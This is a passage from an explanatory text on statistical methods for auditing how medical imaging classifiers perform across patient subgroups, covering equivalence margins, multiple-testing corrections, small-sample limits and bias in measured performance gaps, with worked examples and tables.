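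A significance test has two outcomes, which makes it easy to confuse a lack of data with good performance. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose three outcomes for audits of insurance prices. A company passes if the interval lies entirely within the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. Any other result counts as insufficient information. By this rule, the subgroup with 14 of 20 positives flagged has insufficient information at a margin of 5 points, and so does the comparison of women and men in Zambia at a margin of 0.05.

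The rule also prevents a problem with very large datasets, where a gap of half a point can be statistically significant. The same classifier would pass an equivalence test, because more data make it easier to show that a small gap is within the allowed margin.

### Choosing the margin

An equivalence test can only show that a gap is smaller than a chosen margin, so the result means little unless the margin is sensible. *Making 'null effects' informative* recommends basing the margin on the smallest difference that matters to patients. For back pain rated on a 100 mm scale, researchers have used 9 mm, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same.

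Sensitivity has no such natural unit, but a developer can translate it into missed patients. A 5-point gap means five more missed cases per 100 people with the condition. That might be acceptable for a condition that doctors will check for again in a few months, but not for one that can kill within hours. The margin for specificity can be different, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed diagnosis.

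Analysts should fix the margin before looking at the results. Otherwise they can pass any classifier by choosing a margin just wide enough to contain the interval. They also should not set a wider margin for a small group just because its interval is too wide to fit within a narrow one. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, criticise a fairness criterion that is similarly looser for small groups. It multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population and requires the product to stay below a limit. If the limit is 0.01, even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population.

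### Who should carry the burden of proof

Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to test whether a model performs well enough in every group. The "optimist" assumes it does until the data show otherwise, while the "pessimist" assumes it doesn't. Both use the same interval, extending 1.64 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The optimist accepts the model if the upper limit reaches the required standard in every group, and the pessimist accepts it only if the lower limit does.

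If a classifier flags 14 of 20 positives, the confidence interval for its sensitivity is 53% to 87%. If the required sensitivity is 80%, someone who judges by the upper limit would accept the classifier, and someone who judges by the lower limit would reject it. With thousands of positives, the two would nearly always agree, so the choice of limit matters most for small groups.

One argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever alleges a disparity is that developers often can't prove there is none. MIMIC-IV-ECHO has four American Indian patients, and no developer could find 617 positives from that group at one hospital. A regulator that insisted on proof for every subgroup would keep useful classifiers from everyone, including the patients it wanted to protect. Usual care may not meet the standard either. In Zambia, the radiologists also had lower sensitivity for women than for men,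 so withholding the classifier would not have removed the gap.

Medicine's approach to new products is one reason to put the burden of proof on whoever claims safety. Altman and Bland write that it is usually reasonable not to accept a new treatment without positive evidence for it. They add that when public health is at stake, a lack of evidence may not justify inaction. Huang and Hooker also favour placing the burden on the company in a regulatory audit. The developer of a classifier chooses the test set and can pay for a larger one, but a patient whose disease the classifier misses cannot know whether it misses disease more often in one group.

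The optimist's rule also gives a developer who suspects a problem in a small group a reason not to collect more data, because a wide interval favors the classifier. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in 18 datasets and didn't find it. The level of performance that the optimist would accept tended to rise with more data. But they enlarged the training data, which also improved the models. The incentive is more of a concern when the model is already finished, because new test patients can then reveal its faults but not improve it.

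The burden of proof should depend on what the developer claims. A developer who says that a classifier works equally well for women and men, or that it is valid for Black patients, should have to show it. Neither a non-significant difference nor regulatory approval is enough. Walston and colleagues point out that approval shows that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased in specific subgroups.

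If the developer makes no such claim and the data are insufficient, whether a hospital should use the classifier depends on what it would do without it. A clinic with no radiologist might reasonably use the classifier for a small subgroup while recruiting more patients to test it. A hospital with experienced readers could wait for better evidence or have a reader check every scan the classifier labels negative.

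## Testing many subgroups: Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections

A developer who compares enough subgroups will find significant gaps by chance alone. If there is no true difference, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a significant result. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With 100 tests, Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, put the chance at 99.4%, with five false findings on average.

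Subgroup analyses reach these numbers quickly. The earlier example had 40 combinations of sex, age band, and race or ethnicity. Adding the groups defined by only one or two attributes, such as women or Black women, brings the total to 89. Testing each group on four metrics would take 356 tests.

Corrections for multiple tests reduce false findings by lowering the p-value that counts as significant. This also makes real gaps harder to detect, which is a serious problem in small subgroups because their tests already have little power.

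### Family-wise error rate and false discovery rate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a set of tests, called a family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all differences declared significant, counted as zero when none is declared. If an analysis declares R differences significant and V of them are false,

family-wise error rate = probability that V is at least 1

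false discovery rate = expected value of V/R (zero when R is zero)

If one of an analysis's ten findings is false, the analysis counts as a full error towards the family-wise error rate but as only a tenth of one towards the false discovery rate. If no true gaps exist, every finding is false, so the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is the same or lower, so any method that controls the family-wise error rate also controls the false discovery rate.

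Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced the more lenient measure in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* and used subgroups as one of their examples. When doctors compare two treatments in several subgroups and make a separate recommendation for each, one wrong recommendation doesn't invalidate the others.

Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% means that, averaged over many repetitions of the whole analysis, at most 5% of the significant gaps are expected to be false. The chance that a particular gap is false can be higher or lower than 5%, and if one analysis finds two significant gaps, both could be false.

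### Three procedures applied to eight p-values

Suppose an analyst compares eight subgroups with a reference and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.030, 0.041, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. Without correction, five are significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, m. With eight tests the threshold is 0.00625, and only the p-value of 0.004 passes. If there is no true difference in m₀ of the tests, each of those has at most a 0.05/m chance of passing. The chance that any of them passes is therefore at most m₀ × 0.05/m, which cannot exceed 0.05.

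Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/m. It compares the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the example, 0.004 passes, but 0.012 is above 0.05/7, so Holm's procedure also finds one significant gap.

Holm's procedure limits the family-wise error rate to 5% even though its thresholds rise. The first false finding can occur only at the smallest p-value among the m₀ tests with no true difference. At least m₀ tests remain at that point, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of those m₀ p-values is that low is at most 5%. Holm's procedure always detects at least as many gaps as Bonferroni's, so Bonferroni's has little advantage except simplicity.

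The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with i × 0.05/m. It finds the largest i for which the p-value is at or below that threshold, and declares that result and every result with a smaller p-value significant.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
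| 2 | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |

The highest rank that passes is the second, so Benjamini–Hochberg finds two significant gaps.

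The number of significant gaps can change abruptly. If the fifth p-value were 0.031 instead of 0.041, it would pass its threshold and all five gaps would become significant, including the one at 0.021, which is above its own threshold. If the second were 0.013 instead of 0.012, only one gap would remain significant. In a small subgroup, one more missed patient can move a p-value by more than that.

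Benjamini and Hochberg compare their correction with Bonferroni's using a trial of two treatments for heart attacks in 421 patients. One family of 15 comparisons included deaths in hospital, where p was 0.0095. The Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/15, or 0.0033, so the difference in deaths wasn't significant. Its p-value was the fourth smallest, so its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold was 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013, which made it significant under that correction.

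### Overlapping subgroups

Tests of different subgroups are rarely independent. A Black woman's scan counts in the results for women, for Black patients and for Black women. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any kind of dependence, but the original proof for Benjamini–Hochberg assumed independent tests.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended the proof to a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a large gap in one comparison must make large gaps in the others more likely. One-sided comparisons of several groups with the same reference group meet this condition if the estimates are approximately normal. For example, if White patients are the reference group and the classifier happens to do unusually well on those in the test set, every other group will look worse by comparison.

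Comparing each racial group with everyone else makes the tests negatively dependent instead, because each group's patients are part of the comparison for the other groups. The dependence is weak when the groups are small. If two groups make up 5% and 10% of the positives and sensitivity is the same in every group, the correlation between their estimated gaps is about −0.08. Benjamini and Yekutieli also left open how widely their result applies to two-sided tests, the usual choice in subgroup analyses.

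For any other form of dependence, they proposed a stricter variant that divides 0.05 by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For eight tests the sum is 2.72, so the thresholds start at 0.0023 and rise to 0.0184. None of the eight p-values in the example passes, not even the 0.004 that passed Bonferroni. The variant's thresholds here are below Holm's at every rank, so an analyst worried about dependence among the subgroups would usually do better with Holm.

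### The cost in patients

Correction makes a test less likely to detect a real gap unless the test set grows. Bonferroni over eight tests raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 2.73 standard errors, so the true gap needed for 80% power rises from 2.80 to 3.58 standard errors. To offset this, the number of patients has to grow by the square of that ratio:

(3.58/2.80)² ≈ 1.63

or about 63% more. In the earlier tuberculosis calculation, telling a sensitivity of 95% from one of 85% took 140 positives of each sex. As one of eight comparisons, it would take 229.

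| Tests | Bonferroni threshold | Extra patients for 80% power | Power without extra patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | – | 80% |
| 8 | 0.00625 | 63% | 53% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 90% | 41% |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 111% | 34% |
| 89 | 0.00056 | 135% | 26% |

The Bonferroni threshold is the same for every group, but tests on large groups can often still meet it. With 20 positives in the smaller group, the correction raises the smallest gap a test can reliably detect from about 22 percentage points to about 29, no matter how many patients the other group has.

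In simulations with 4 to 64 tests, Benjamini and Hochberg found that their correction detected more true differences than Bonferroni, although the power of every method fell as the number of tests grew.

### The smallest p-value a group can reach

Some groups are so small that no result can pass a corrected threshold, however the classifier performs on them. This is easiest to see with Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples. The test holds the total number of missed patients fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them between the groups at least as unevenly as observed.

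Suppose one group has 2 positive patients and the other has 10. The most uneven result is that the classifier misses both patients in the small group and none in the other. If all 12 patients were equally likely to be missed, the two misses could be any of 66 pairs, only one of which is the pair in the small group. The p-value is therefore 1/66, or about 0.015, and no other result gives a smaller one.

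This p-value is significant on its own, but it cannot meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625 for eight tests. Even if the classifier missed every positive in the small group, the difference would not be significant after correction.

| Positives in small group | Positives in other group | Smallest possible p-value | Can pass 0.05? | Can pass 0.00625? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.091 | No | No |
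| 2 | 10 | 0.015 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 10 | 0.0035 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0010 | Yes | Yes |

A subgroup with three positive cases can pass the corrected significance threshold only if the classifier misses all three and no positive cases outside it. Even if the classifier's true sensitivity in that subgroup were as low as 50%, it would miss all three only 12.5% of the time.

Adding positive patients to the other group helps only if the classifier finds nearly all of them. If it misses both positives in the small group and finds all 17 in the other, the p-value is 0.0058, the smallest possible with these counts and just low enough to pass the corrected threshold. If it misses both but finds only 340 of 400 in the other group, the p-value rises to 0.023, which is too high.

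Under Benjamini–Hochberg, whether the small group's gap is significant depends on the other groups' p-values. A p-value of 0.015 passes if it ranks third among eight, where the threshold is 0.01875. If it replaces 0.80 in the example, the procedure finds five significant gaps: the small group's, the two it found before, and those at 0.021 and 0.030. If the other seven p-values were all above 0.05, the same two missed patients would not produce a significant result.

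An analyst can leave groups out of the correction if they cannot reach the significance threshold whatever their results. A group's smallest possible p-value depends on the group sizes and the total number of misses, not on which group the missed patients belong to, so the analyst can calculate it before comparing the groups. If only five of eight groups can reach 0.01, a threshold of 0.05/5 keeps the family-wise error rate below 5%. This threshold is less strict than the 0.05/8 used when correcting for all eight groups, but the other three groups still have no usable test.

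Exact tests also produce fewer false findings than the 5% level suggests. In the comparison of 2 positives with 10, if the classifier misses two patients in total, the chance of a false finding is 1.5%. The 64% chance of at least one false finding in 20 tests is therefore an overestimate when the groups are very small. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid for independent exact tests, though it is stricter than intended.

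### Why correction cannot rescue a result

None of these procedures uses a threshold above 0.05, so a p-value above 0.05 stays non-significant after correction, whatever the other results are. Feeney and colleagues found no significant differences in TMED-2 even before correction, so Benjamini–Hochberg could not have changed their conclusion.

The one exception is when the analyst accepts a higher error rate, and therefore more false findings. With a false discovery rate of 10% instead of 5%, a p-value of 0.08 can become significant if enough of the other p-values are small.

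When a gap loses significance after correction, that is not evidence of equal performance either. In the example, the gap with a p-value of 0.012 stays the same size after a Bonferroni correction, and its confidence interval also stays the same unless the analyst widens it to match the corrected threshold.

### How *meval* tests subgroups

The *meval* toolbox applies these ideas to medical imaging. Its developers, Sutariya and Petersen, wanted to avoid testing every pair of subgroups. The 89 groups above would form 3,916 pairs, and some comparisons would make little sense, such as women against young women.

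The toolbox instead compares each group with its complement, meaning patients who differ on every attribute that defines the group. For women under 25, the complement is men aged 25 or over, so women aged 25 or over and men under 25 are in neither group. This reduces the number of tests from 3,916 to 89.

Leaving these patients out reduces precision only slightly. Suppose the 40 combinations of sex, age band and race are equally large. The complement of any one combination then contains 12 of the other 39, but the standard error of the gap is only about 3% larger than with all 39, because most of that error comes from the small group. The bigger drawback is that the gap is harder to interpret. If the classifier does worse for women under 25 than for men aged 25 or over, the cause could be sex, age or the combination.

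The toolbox calculates p-values with a studentized permutation test, which works for almost any metric:

1. Calculate the gap between the group and its complement, and divide it by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the patients, then calculate the gap and its standard error again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the standardised gap is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

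Studentizing a statistic means dividing it by its standard error. The two groups can have equal sensitivity or AUROC but differ in other ways, such as disease prevalence or the spread of scores. Those differences can make an ordinary permutation test indicate a performance gap where there is none. Studentizing corrects this in large samples, but not reliably in groups of a few patients.

*meval* then applies Holm's correction. With 89 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00056 for any gap to be significant. A test that uses 1,000 random shuffles cannot produce a p-value much below 0.001, so it could not find any gap significant. The number of shuffles therefore has to grow with the number of groups.

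### Finding bad groups and certifying good ones

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish between flagging groups for which a model performs worse than some tolerance allows and certifying groups for which it performs adequately. They argue that a false certificate does more harm than a false flag, so they control the family-wise error rate when certifying but only the false discovery rate when flagging.

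To certify groups, they calculate bounds on the performance gap that hold for all groups at once:

1. Resample the whole test set with replacement and recalculate every group's gap.
2. For each group, measure how far the new gap is from the original one, on a scale that allows for the group's size.
3. Record the largest of these deviations across all groups.
4. Repeat many times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values to set every group's margin of error.

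Each resample keeps a patient's full set of attributes, so the method accounts for overlap between groups. The Bonferroni correction does not, so it is stricter than necessary when the groups share many patients.

Very small groups still get wide bounds. The analyst chooses a minimum share of the test set, 1% in the paper's examples, and below that share the margin no longer follows the usual square-root rule. A group half the minimum size gets a margin four times as wide as a group at the minimum, compared with 1.4 times under the square-root rule.

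Cherian and Candès tested the bounds on simulated data, aiming for all of them to hold in 90% of audits. With 100 observations, all the bounds held in 84% of the simulated audits, and the method certified 15% of the groups that should have been certified. With 1,600 observations, those figures rose to 88% and 74%.

One auditing method flags groups by calculating a p-value for each and applying Benjamini–Hochberg. If the analyst knows the reference value in advance, this provably controls the false discovery rate in large samples when the groups don't overlap, or when they overlap but each person's result is simply right or wrong. In 1,000 simulated audits of income predictions, the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% target at every sample size, even in tasks that broke these assumptions.

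They also audited COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups whose false-positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, again with a false discovery rate of 10%. The method identified nearly every subgroup of people under 25.

This method is poorly suited to subgroups with few positives because it calculates p-values using a normal approximation and a bootstrap standard error. Suppose a classifier misses both positives in a group. The bootstrap then shows no variation within the group, as with the zero-width intervals described earlier. The p-value would be practically zero and would remain significant after any correction, whereas Fisher's test gave 0.015 or 0.023 for the same misses in the examples above. The theory assumes that groups aren't tiny, but software will still calculate a p-value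 when they are.

### Whether to correct at all in a safety audit

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case against correcting for multiple tests in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Correction reduces false findings, but it also hides more real differences. Rothman objected to the idea behind routine correction, that chance is the default explanation for whatever researchers observe. He argued that scientists who are too afraid of following a wrong lead will miss important findings.

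This argument seems especially strong for a safety audit. If an analyst misses a real gap, patients may go undiagnosed for years, whereas a false report may only require the developer to collect more scans. A classifier could also plausibly work differently in some groups, so chance is not an obvious default explanation for a gap.

Perneger also objected in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* that the correction makes the interpretation of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. If a classifier misses most of the positives among Black women, it is odd for that result to become less convincing because the analyst also looked at older men.

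Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies to both objections. Running more tests makes false findings more likely even if chance explains only some of the results. With two tests where no true difference exists, the family-wise error rate is already almost 10%. Frane also points out that a higher false-positive rate always increases power, so the same argument could justify a threshold of 0.20 for a single test. The proper way to miss fewer real differences is to use a larger sample.

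That last reply is less helpful for small subgroups. A developer can't quickly get a larger sample from a hospital with four American Indian patients. For such cases, Frane advises avoiding firm claims until a larger study can confirm them. This is reasonable for a scientific claim, but a hospital still has to decide whether to use the classifier in the meantime.

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. They say Bonferroni makes sense only if real differences are very unlikely and false findings are far more harmful than missed ones to everyone affected. Subgroup audits rarely meet either condition. But Greenland and Hofman call it unwise to make no formal correction when an analysis has several related questions, and very misleading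 when researchers search through many weak possibilities. They recommend hierarchical models, which estimate all the groups together.

To see the trade-off, suppose two of eight groups have real gaps, which an uncorrected test would detect with 80% power, and the other six have none.

| Average per audit | No correction | Bonferroni |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False findings | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Real gaps missed | 0.40 | 0.95 |

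Compared with no correction, Bonferroni prevents about 0.25 false findings per audit but misses about 0.5 more real gaps, so it is worthwhile only if a false finding is at least twice as harmful as a missed gap. With 20% power, which is more typical of small groups, it would prevent the same number of false findings but miss only 0.29 more real gaps, because the uncorrected test already misses most of them. The two effects would then nearly balance, but either approach would find few real gaps.

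The harm from a false finding depends on how people respond to it. If a significant gap only leads them to check it again in new patients, a false one wastes some time and money, and an uncorrected test or a lenient false discovery rate is easy to defend. But a false finding can harm the patients the audit was meant to protect if it leads the developer to lower the cut-off for one group or a hospital to stop using the classifier for that group.

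To claim that the gap is below 5 points in all eight groups, a developer can run an equivalence test in each group and make the claim only if every test succeeds. This needs no correction. If one group really has a larger gap, its test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly succeeding, so the overall claim has at most that chance too. However, with 80% power in each of eight independent tests, all eight succeed only 17% of the time. If the developer instead publishes a list of whichever groups passed, correction is needed because each group is a separate chance for a false pass.

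### Which tests belong to the family

Every correction depends on which tests the analyst counts. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a cancer drug study that compared the drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for an index of how well patients could function. Multiplying this p-value by ten gives 0.07, which isn't significant. But if the researchers had in advance named that index as their main interest, the p-value would have needed no correction. A second team that received only the data on the index could also have called the result significant.

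A classifier's subgroup result can likewise be significant in one analysis but not in another. A hospital that compares only its Black patients with everyone else and gets a p-value of 0.03 has a significant result at the 0.05 level. If a developer gets the same result as one of eight comparisons, it may not be significant after correction. The data contain the same information about Black patients, but the developer is trying to limit errors across eight comparisons rather than one.

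Frane argues that choosing a family of tests takes judgement but is no more arbitrary than choosing a sample size or a clinically important difference. Critics of correction often call the choice arbitrary because a family could include every test in a researcher's career. Most readers of a study want to know about that investigation, so its related tests are a sensible family.

The choice of family can matter less when controlling the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a disputed 1979 study of lead exposure in children, which had 35 outcomes in three families: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and verbal processing and reaction times. Controlling the family-wise error rate gave six significant outcomes when they corrected each family separately and two when they corrected all 35 together. Benjamini–Hochberg gave nine either way. Such agreement isn't guaranteed,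 as the earlier examples with eight p-values show, but adding tests doesn't necessarily lower every threshold when some of them also have small p-values.

Developers have a reason to choose large families of tests. A developer who adds 12 groups of little interest to an audit of eight lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 0.00625 to 0.0025, which makes a real gap in any of the original groups easier to dismiss. An analyst who wants to report a gap has a reason to leave groups out.

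Fixing the family in a written plan before the analysis prevents both. According to Pawitan and Sjölander, FDA guidance for clinical trials already recommends that the plan describe any correction or explain why none is necessary. For an imaging classifier, the plan might correct a few main comparisons, such as those by sex and by race and ethnicity, and label all finer combinations exploratory. The plan must also specify whether sensitivity, specificity and AUROC count as separate tests. Publishing every uncorrected p-value, including the large ones, lets readers who prefer a different family apply their own correction.

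### Groups chosen after seeing the results

No correction works properly if the analyst chooses which groups to test after seeing the results. *meval* calls this "hypothesizing after the results are known". Suppose an analyst looks through 20 groups with no true gaps and tests only the one that looks worst. Half the time, the smallest of 20 independent p-values is below 0.034. Readers who see a single test with a p-value of 0.03 have no reason to suspect that the analyst looked at 19 other groups.

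A p-value describes how often a procedure would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed by chance, and picking the worst group is part of the procedure. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, argue that how and when an investigator came up with an idea has no bearing on whether a finding is valid. This is right about whether the gap is real, but the p-value still depends on how the group was chosen.

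Correcting for 20 tests is enough if the analyst considered only 20 groups, but often nobody knows how many the analyst considered. An analyst who notices poor results among older women scanned on one type of machine might have noticed many other patterns instead. Frane warns that correcting only for the tests researchers formally ran can then create a false sense of security.

Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data. The analyst searches one part for groups on which the classifier performs poorly, for example with a regression tree that divides patients by age, sex and other attributes, and then tests only those groups on the other part. The p-values are valid because the test patients played no role in choosing the groups. But an even split leaves about 10 positives for the test in a subgroup of 20, and about 2 in a subgroup of 4. In most comparisons, that is too few to pass a Bonferroni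 threshold for eight tests. For groups this small, the analyst has to test the suspected gap on new patients.

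## Why observed gaps between small subgroups tend to be too large

Singling out the worst-looking group exaggerates its gap, but chance also inflates gaps in audits that report every group. If a classifier works equally well for two groups, the estimated difference between them is positive in some test sets and negative in others, and it averages zero. Most audits drop the sign and report only the size of the difference. The size can't be negative, so its average is above zero whenever there is sampling error.

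### Gaps between equally good groups

If the estimated difference roughly follows a normal distribution centred on zero, its average size is

expected absolute gap = √(2/π) × standard error ≈ 0.80 × standard error

In the earlier comparison of groups with 20 and 400 positives, both with a true sensitivity of 85%, the standard error of the difference was 8.2 percentage points. The absolute observed gap therefore averages about 6.5 points, although the true gap is zero.

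In the smallest groups, some gap is unavoidable. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) shows that accuracy, precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) move in jumps as the size of a small sample changes. A group with four positives can have an observed sensitivity of 75% or 100% but nothing in between. If the larger group's observed sensitivity is 85%, the gap is at least 10 points.

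Audits of several groups often report the gap between the best and worst groups, which grows with the number of groups. The table shows the expected gap in percentage points, calculated with the normal approximation, when every group has a true sensitivity of 85%.

| Groups | 20 positives each | 100 positives each | 400 positives each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
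| 5 | 18.6 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 11.0 | 5.5 |

With five groups of 20, the approximation gives an expected gap of about 19 points, close to the 18.2 from an exact binomial calculation. An audit may therefore find a larger gap by race (five groups) than by sex (two groups) only because there are more racial groups and they are smaller.

The overestimate shrinks as the true gap grows. If the standard error stays at 8.2 points, the observed absolute gap averages 7.7 points when the true gap is 5 points. When the true gap is 20 points, the average is 20.0, because the estimate almost never has the wrong sign.

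Researchers can also measure the effect of chance directly, by drawing small samples from a large group. Liang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing Fairness Evaluation of Radiology AI Model*, did this with two networks that detect cardiovascular disease on CT scans from lung cancer screening. The test set had 12,641 exams from White patients and 371 from Black patients. One network's accuracy was 85.1% for White patients and 82.5% for Black patients, a significant difference by the conventional test. But accuracy in random draws of 371 White exams had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and compared with that spread, the gap had a p-value of 0.076. This value appears to be one-sided, in which case the two-sided value would be about 0.15. The other network's gap was 7 points and remained significant. Patients in the dataset had about four exams each, so these draws probably underestimate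 the real sampling error.

When Liang and colleagues compared whole ROC curves, they concluded that both networks had a fairness problem. The network with the smaller accuracy gap did significantly better on the White draws than on the Black group 2,360 times and significantly worse 22 times. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every comparison reuses the same 371 exams from Black patients. They also replaced the Black group with an equally sized random set of White exams, and repeated this 100 times. Most sets gave few significant comparisons, but some gave unusually many. Liang and colleagues suggest that those sets contained hard cases. If so, hard cases could also have ended up in the Black group by chance.

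### Correcting the variance across groups

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six measures of how much a model's performance differs across groups, including the largest gap, the ratio of best to worst and the variance. In simulations that divided about 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures were too high on average, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

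The variance is the easiest to correct, because its bias has a simple formula. With K groups and a standard error of σₖ in group k,

expected observed variance = true variance + average of σₖ²

This holds because each observed result is the group's true performance plus a sampling error, and independent errors add their own variance to the total. The corrected estimator subtracts an estimate of the average:

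corrected variance = observed variance − average of estimated σₖ²

Suppose five groups have 20 positives each, and the classifier flags 19, 18, 18, 16 and 14 of them. The sensitivities are 95%, 90%, 90%, 80% and 70%, with a mean of 85%. Their observed variance is 100 squared percentage points, or a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimated sampling variances, p̂(1 − p̂)/20, average 60. Subtracting that average from the observed variance leaves a corrected variance of 40, or a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

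The correction gives a negative result when the groups differ less than chance would predict. Lum and colleagues follow convention and replace negative values with zero. This is sensible for a single audit, but it makes the average over many audits slightly too high again.

In very small groups, the correction also subtracts too little, because estimates based on observed proportions understate the sampling variance, as they do in the bootstrap. If the classifier flags everyone in a group, that group adds nothing to the correction, even if it has only two positives. The corrected variance can't be used to identify which group has the problem.

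### Why bootstrap intervals for these measures fail

Ordinary bootstrap intervals for the largest gap or the variance can miss the true value almost every time, because resampling adds a second round of sampling error to the error already in the test set.

Take five groups of 20 positives with a true sensitivity of 85% in each. The true variance across groups is zero, but the test set's sampling error raises the expected observed variance to 64. Resampling each group adds another 61, so the variance in a bootstrap resample averages about 124. Applying the correction to each resample removes only about half of that. Lum and colleagues therefore propose a double correction, which subtracts

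2p\*(1 − p\*)/n − p\*(1 − p\*)/n²

for each group, averaged over the groups, where p\* is the group's result in the resample and n is its size.

The test used 100 simulated groups averaging 50 people each, either all the same size or ranging from 10 to 90 people. The table shows how often the nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

| Group sizes | True performance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
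| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 80% in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | 80% in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | 10% to 90% | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Few audits have 100 groups, but the problem in the first two rows also occurs with five. An uncorrected interval for the largest gap can include zero only if all the groups have identical results in at least 2.5% of resamples. With five groups of 20 and a sensitivity around 85%, the results are identical in less than 0.2% of resamples. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of a true gap.

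The choice of method can change a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test set, and the oldest age group 0.1%. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in sensitivity excluded zero by race and by age, but both double-corrected intervals included it.

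### Comparing a reported gap with a fair model

Instead of correcting the measure, an analyst can work out how large a gap a perfectly fair model would produce at the same group sizes. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *FRAME*, do this for medical imaging. The name is short for Fair-model Reference And Mechanism Evaluation, and the first part works as follows:

1. Assume that every group's true performance equals the model's overall performance.
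2. Draw a random result for each group, using its actual number of patients. For sensitivity or the false-positive rate, this is a binomial draw. For AUROC, it is a normal draw with Hanley and McNeil's standard error.
3. Record the distance from the best group to the worst.
4. Repeat 2,000 times. The average distance is the fair-model reference.

The p-value is the share of draws with a gap at least as large as the reported one. In the example with sensitivities from 70% to 95%, the reported gap is 25 points and the reference gap is about 18 points, or 73% of the reported gap. A perfectly fair model would produce a gap of at least 25 points about a quarter of the time.

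Lotfinia and colleagues assembled 702,206 chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images, and tested 36 encoders, which are networks that convert an image into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier to use. Their main result covers 130 combinations of 10 of those encoders with 13 chest X-ray findings. The reference was a median 41% of the observed AUROC gap by race and 22% by age. The gap was significantly larger than the reference in 79 of the 130 combinations for race and 116 for age.

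Chance matters even in a test set of 125,992 chest X-rays, because some subgroups are small. The smallest racial group, Hispanic or Latino patients, had only 2,180 X-rays from 552 patients. For some findings, the smallest racial group had between 20 and 34 positives. The smallest age band was much larger, with 14,566 images.

The method doesn't need the model or the images, so Lotfinia and colleagues also applied it to 89 gaps from nine published studies.

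| Type of gap | Number | Reference as a median share of the gap | Significantly above the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity or false-positive rate | 53 | 25% | 40 |
| AUROC | 36 | 70% | 1 |

In 22 of the 89 comparisons, the reported gap was smaller than the reference, which is the average gap a fair model would produce. In one comparison of brain tumours without a particular mutation, the smallest racial group had nine cases. The reported gap in sensitivity was 11.0 points, but a fair model would have produced a gap of 12.5 points on average.

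These studies are not a systematic sample. Lotfinia and colleagues screened 22 studies and excluded 13, mostly because those used other metrics or showed their results only in charts. Twenty of the 36 AUROC gaps come from one abdominal CT study that tested ten versions of a model on the same patients, so these gaps are not independent.

### What the percentages mean

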